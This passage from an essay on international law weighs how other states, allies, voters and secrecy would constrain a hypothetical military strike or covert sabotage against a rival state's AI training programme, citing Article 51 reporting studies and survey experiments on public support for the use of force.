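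A third state, C, has no advanced AI programme and fears both A and B. For C, *L* is zero, so a rule confined to AI training, though worded generally, would put nothing of C's at risk. C would have more to lose if its lawyers relied on a wider principle, that a state may destroy any dangerous capability at the last moment, because that principle would also cover C's missile factories and reactors. C will therefore insist that AI is a special case, and other states will ask it to explain why. Even so, having to state a general rule would do little to restrain a nuclear-armed state that had fallen far behind in AI.

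### Other governments can refuse the claim

If other states reject the new exception that A needs, A's strike remains a breach and the next attacker cannot cite the exception as accepted law, although A will already have destroyed the data centre.

Governments rarely say publicly what they think of a claim of self-defence. *Quantum of Silence*, a Harvard study by Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019), found that most legal positions on the use of force draw no detectable public response. It catalogues more than 400 communications that states sent to the Security Council under Article 51 between 1945 and 2018.

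*The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions* (Green, 2015) identified 200 such reports from 1998 to 2013, 103 of them from Iraq. No formal decision of the Council in those sixteen years cited any of them, and Green found no member that referred to one in an open session. Other states replied to only a handful, and each reply came from the government accused in the report. The Council adopted 139 resolutions, statements and other decisions about situations that the reports also described, but Green could not tell whether the reports had influenced them.

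States have since invoked the article more often. Mexico counted at least 78 invocations between 2021 and February 2025, according to Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025). Legal advisers to Council members usually discuss the letters informally, but a letter does not automatically lead to a meeting. Many letters also contain little that others could respond to. For example, Britain and France explained their operations in Syria in much less detail than the United States did.

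Some governments may be silent because they do not know about a letter. Lewis and colleagues point out that the UN does not routinely tell its members when one arrives. Yet scholars who treat silence as legally important mostly use it to support wider rights to use force, and A's lawyers could do the same.

An argument that silence means acceptance would be weak. Most states at a 2021 meeting on Article 51 rejected that idea, according to a summary circulated by the United Nations (2021). Mexico repeated the point in a 2025 paper on new readings of the article, also published by the United Nations. A paper for the Council of Europe adds that courts have mostly interpreted silence in territorial disputes between two states, arising from events in the nineteenth or early twentieth century. Those cases are a poor guide to interpreting the silence of more than 190 governments about a letter citing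 Article 51.

General statements like Mexico's are an easy way for states to reject a claim, and states can make them before anyone bombs a data centre. States may not need a new treaty. Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that attempts to remove ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new technologies, while some kinds of flexibility help states to agree. If that is right, governments might settle the matter by saying often enough that training an AI system is not an armed attack.

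A strike on a leading AI company would also attract far more attention than the usual Article 51 letter, so the low rate of replies to those letters probably understates how many states would react. But many governments let a regional bloc speak for them after the Maduro raid, so the number responding individually could still be limited.

Sceptics will say that the strike happened anyway, even if the rule survived. That objection holds for a government that expects to strike only once. Acceptance of its legal claim matters more to a government that wants a lasting right to police other countries' AI programmes, because it would have to defend that claim every few years.

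### Allies with lawyers of their own

A strike on one building may not require an ally's help, but a campaign against dozens of sites would probably need foreign bases and intelligence. An ally's lawyers would have to consider whether their state would be legally responsible if it helped.

That worry has some basis. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland for its part in the CIA's secret detention programme and ordered it to compensate victims. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt, 2025) observes that the United States, which ran the programme, faced few direct consequences from international courts. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands partly responsible for the deaths of hundreds of civilians in Bosnia in 1995, where Dutch troops were serving as UN peacekeepers. Neither ruling, however, was about starting a war.

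Cases where legal advice made an ally withhold military help are harder to document. Britain's reported refusal to lend its bases for the 2026 attack on Iran is the best example here, but it rests on press accounts of confidential advice. Morse and Pratt also note that fourteen states had withdrawn their troops from the coalition in Iraq by early 2005. International support for American policy had fallen sharply by then, but the number of withdrawals does not show whether any government left for legal reasons.

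An ally as frightened of B as A is may find lawyers who approve of the strike. The British case also suggests that allies' legal objections are more likely to affect the terms of their help than to prevent a war. Such objections would constrain a long campaign against B's AI industry more than a single night's bombing.

### What survey experiments show about voters

Voters might oppose a strike because they hear that it is illegal. Researchers test this with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to groups, give each group different information about the same policy, and compare the groups' answers. Because who hears about the law is random, any clear difference between the groups is an effect of that information.

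In *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes*, Kreps and Wallace (2016) asked Americans about attacks on suspected terrorists. In *Rulers or Rules?*, Strezhnev, Simmons and Kim (2019) asked whether legal criticism still works when a country's own leaders back the policy, using refugee restrictions as their example. In *What Drives Support for Armed Humanitarian Intervention?*, Mazepus, Aloyo and Kubalová (2024) described a hypothetical intervention to stop mass atrocities. Morse and Pratt asked whether people would punish a foreign government accused of an invasion or of human rights abuses.

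| Subject | Sample | What varied | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strikes | About 2,000 US adults, 2013 | Who spoke, and whether they argued from law or effectiveness | Legal criticism cut approval by 6 to 8 per cent, about twice the effect of criticism on effectiveness |
| Refugee limits | Adults in the US, Australia and India | A message that the policy was illegal, and government endorsement | The legal message cut support by at most 10 percentage points |
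| Humanitarian intervention | 1,606 Dutch adults, 2022 | Legal, illegal or no information; high, low or uncertain chance of success | Legality raised support by 0.21 standard deviations; illegality had no significant effect |
| Foreign violations | About 2,800 US adults and 285 officials, 2024 | The accused government's excuse, and a UN reply | Among US adults, pleading special circumstances cut willingness to punish by 0.28, about a third of a standard deviation; a UN reply restored 0.1 |

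(A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small.)

In the drone experiment, the United Nations and Human Rights Watch criticised the strikes and the Joint Chiefs of Staff defended them. OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes*, a summary by the two researchers, reports that the government's arguments had little additional effect. The critics' legal arguments concerned either the target state's sovereignty or harm to civilians, so only some of them addressed the right to use force. An earlier experiment, which the researchers discuss in Just Security's *Public Opinion, International Law, and Drone Strikes*, was less encouraging for law, because whether the strikes had international legal authorisation made no statistically significant difference.

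A critic writing for openDemocracy objected that the drone experiment did not compare drones with other options. That comparison would matter for State A too. Voters who dislike an illegal air strike may dislike it more if they know that a blockade, sabotage or an offer of mutual inspection is still possible, and less if they think the only alternative is to do nothing.

The refugee experiment is further from war, but it tests the important objection that people follow their leaders on questions of law. Strezhnev and colleagues found no evidence that government endorsement weakened the legal message. Among American Republicans, the president's backing made people more likely to think the policy was legal, but it did not change how many supported it.

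The Dutch results suggest that State A would miss out on extra public support by striking without authorisation, rather than lose support for acting illegally. Average support was 4.95 when the Security Council had authorised the intervention, 4.64 when people heard nothing about legality and 4.51 when it was illegal. The last two figures do not differ significantly. Mazepus and colleagues think people may assume that interventions are illegal unless told otherwise, or may not consider illegality a serious fault. On average, people supported even an illegal intervention with a 20 per cent chance of success. However, that intervention was meant to save foreign civilians, and people might be less supportive of an attack on a company's data centre.

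Morse and Pratt's experiment is the closest to A's position, because it includes the excuse that a guilty government offers. In the invasion story, the government either declined to comment, denied involvement, called the rules on force obsolete, or said it was defending itself against countries that harbour terrorists. The self-defence plea was one sentence long and offered no evidence. People who read an excuse of this kind were still less willing to punish the government than those who read that it had declined to comment. When a UN expert body answered that the attack was a flagrant violation, the excuse lost only about a third of its effect. These figures combine the invasion story with one about political prisoners, but the results for the two did not differ significantly.

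This helps A, whose letter would be much better than the one in the experiment. Calling the law obsolete did not significantly change willingness to punish. Governments therefore have a reason to claim an exception within the rule rather than attack it.

Foreign policy officials in nine countries answered much as the American public did. Self-defence and similar pleas strongly influenced officials from the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, but had no significant effect on those from India, Pakistan, South Africa, Nigeria and the Philippines. The sample was too small to show that the two groups differ, and only about 2 per cent of the officials contacted took part. If the difference is real, A could persuade some wealthy allies and still fail to win the broad agreement that a new legal exception needs.

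Legal criticism can also backfire. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, ran large experiments in four countries, including India and South Africa. Accusations of illegality persuaded some people and hardened the views of others, depending on what they already believed and whether they trusted the source. Some of the public's respect for the law on force may also not apply to a missile strike, because a strike takes no land. Cavari, Efrat and Yair, in *Contemplating Conquest*, found that Israelis were more willing to support military control of seized Syrian land than settlement or annexation.

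None of these experiments involved an attack on an AI programme. If an effect of seven percentage points carried over, support for a strike would fall, for example, from 65 to 58 per cent, or from 52 to 45. The first fall would hardly worry a government, but the second would leave it without majority support. Kreps and Wallace suggest that public opinion may affect how long a government can keep using force more than whether it starts. Since voters also react after the event, public opinion too would limit a long campaign more than it would a surprise attack.

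### Which limits survive each critique

Hart's concept of open texture does not remove any of the four limits. It shows only that a rule's application is unsettled in borderline cases, and other governments' reactions to a strike would help to settle it.

Koskenniemi's grammar of legal argument also requires generality, meaning that a reason has to apply to more than one state. He would call a refusal by other governments a political choice that they defend in legal terms, and would deny that it proves A wrong in law. That distinction matters to a lawyer judging A's case, but A loses the use of a closed air base whether the reasons for closing it were legal or political.

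Under Goldsmith and Posner's theory, an unchanged rule restrains no state by itself. The self-interested states in their theory do care about copycat attacks and losing bases, but Goldsmith and Posner would say that law adds nothing to these fears, since an ally might refuse to help only because it was afraid of B's missiles. Answering them would require a case where an ally's interests clearly favoured helping but its lawyers stopped it, and even Britain had mixed interests in 2026. The survey experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers varied the legal information. They are the cleanest evidence that legal argument has some effect, although they measure opinions and not decisions to go to war.

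Hurd's theory gives most weight to allies and voters, because a legal justification is useful when it wins their support. He would expect acceptance to be the weakest limit, because a powerful state can repeat its claim until others stop objecting. Generality would also do little to limit such a state if no other state had the weapons to use the rule.

### How secrecy avoids the limits

All this assumes that A acknowledges what it did. If A corrupts B's training data and says nothing about it, A puts forward no rule that B could use in reply, other governments have no claim to reject, and voters have nothing to judge.

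The law itself may push governments toward secrecy. In *In the Shadow of International Law*, Poznansky argues that American officials planning to overthrow Fidel Castro in 1961 did not want to violate the rule against intervention openly, so they chose a covert operation that they knew was less likely to succeed, and it failed. On this account, the law did affect what the United States did, which counts against the claim that it has no effect, but it made the intervention secret instead of preventing it. Poznansky acknowledges Iraq in 2003 as a counterexample. Responsible Statecraft (2021) concludes from it that a government is sometimes so determined to attack that it does so openly even without legal cover.

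States have historically treated the limits on what they may do inside other countries as not applying to intelligence operations, according to Deeks (2016), in *Intelligence Agencies and International Law*. *Pragmatism and Principle*, a reply to Deeks, explains that Deeks proposes a sliding scale, on which agencies should follow rules that protect individuals more strictly than rules that protect state sovereignty. Spoiling a training run would mostly fall on the lenient side of that scale, but shutting down a data centre that hospitals rely on would not, because it could harm patients.

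A state cannot report a covert operation to the Security Council and keep it covert. Green argues that failing to report does not by itself make self-defence unlawful, though a court may take it as a sign that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence. Judge Schwebel, dissenting in *Nicaragua*, thought it would be "bizarre" if aggressors could act in secret but their victims could not. Sabotage below the threshold of force creates no duty to report.

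It is disputed whether a secret breach harms the law less than an open one. Anderson (2015), in *Black Holes and Open Secrets*, introduces an article by Alexandra Perina, a State Department lawyer, who thinks a secret breach may do less damage because it sets no precedent. But she adds that when people learn of conduct that a government will not acknowledge, they may begin to doubt that anyone feels bound by the rule.

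Allies remain a partial check on such a strike, because they may have to know about it. Poland's role in the CIA programme was secret, but a court still held Poland responsible years later. An ally that secretly supplies intelligence for sabotage takes a similar risk. However, A may need less help to corrupt data than to bomb dozens of buildings.

The protection also depends on B not finding out. In Morse and Pratt's experiment, a flat denial reduced willingness to punish by 0.16, but a UN statement that the evidence proved the government's guilt cancelled the effect. A government that admitted the act and pleaded special circumstances kept most of its advantage after the UN responded. A would therefore do better to argue its case openly if exposure were likely, but B may never trace a spoiled training run to sabotage.
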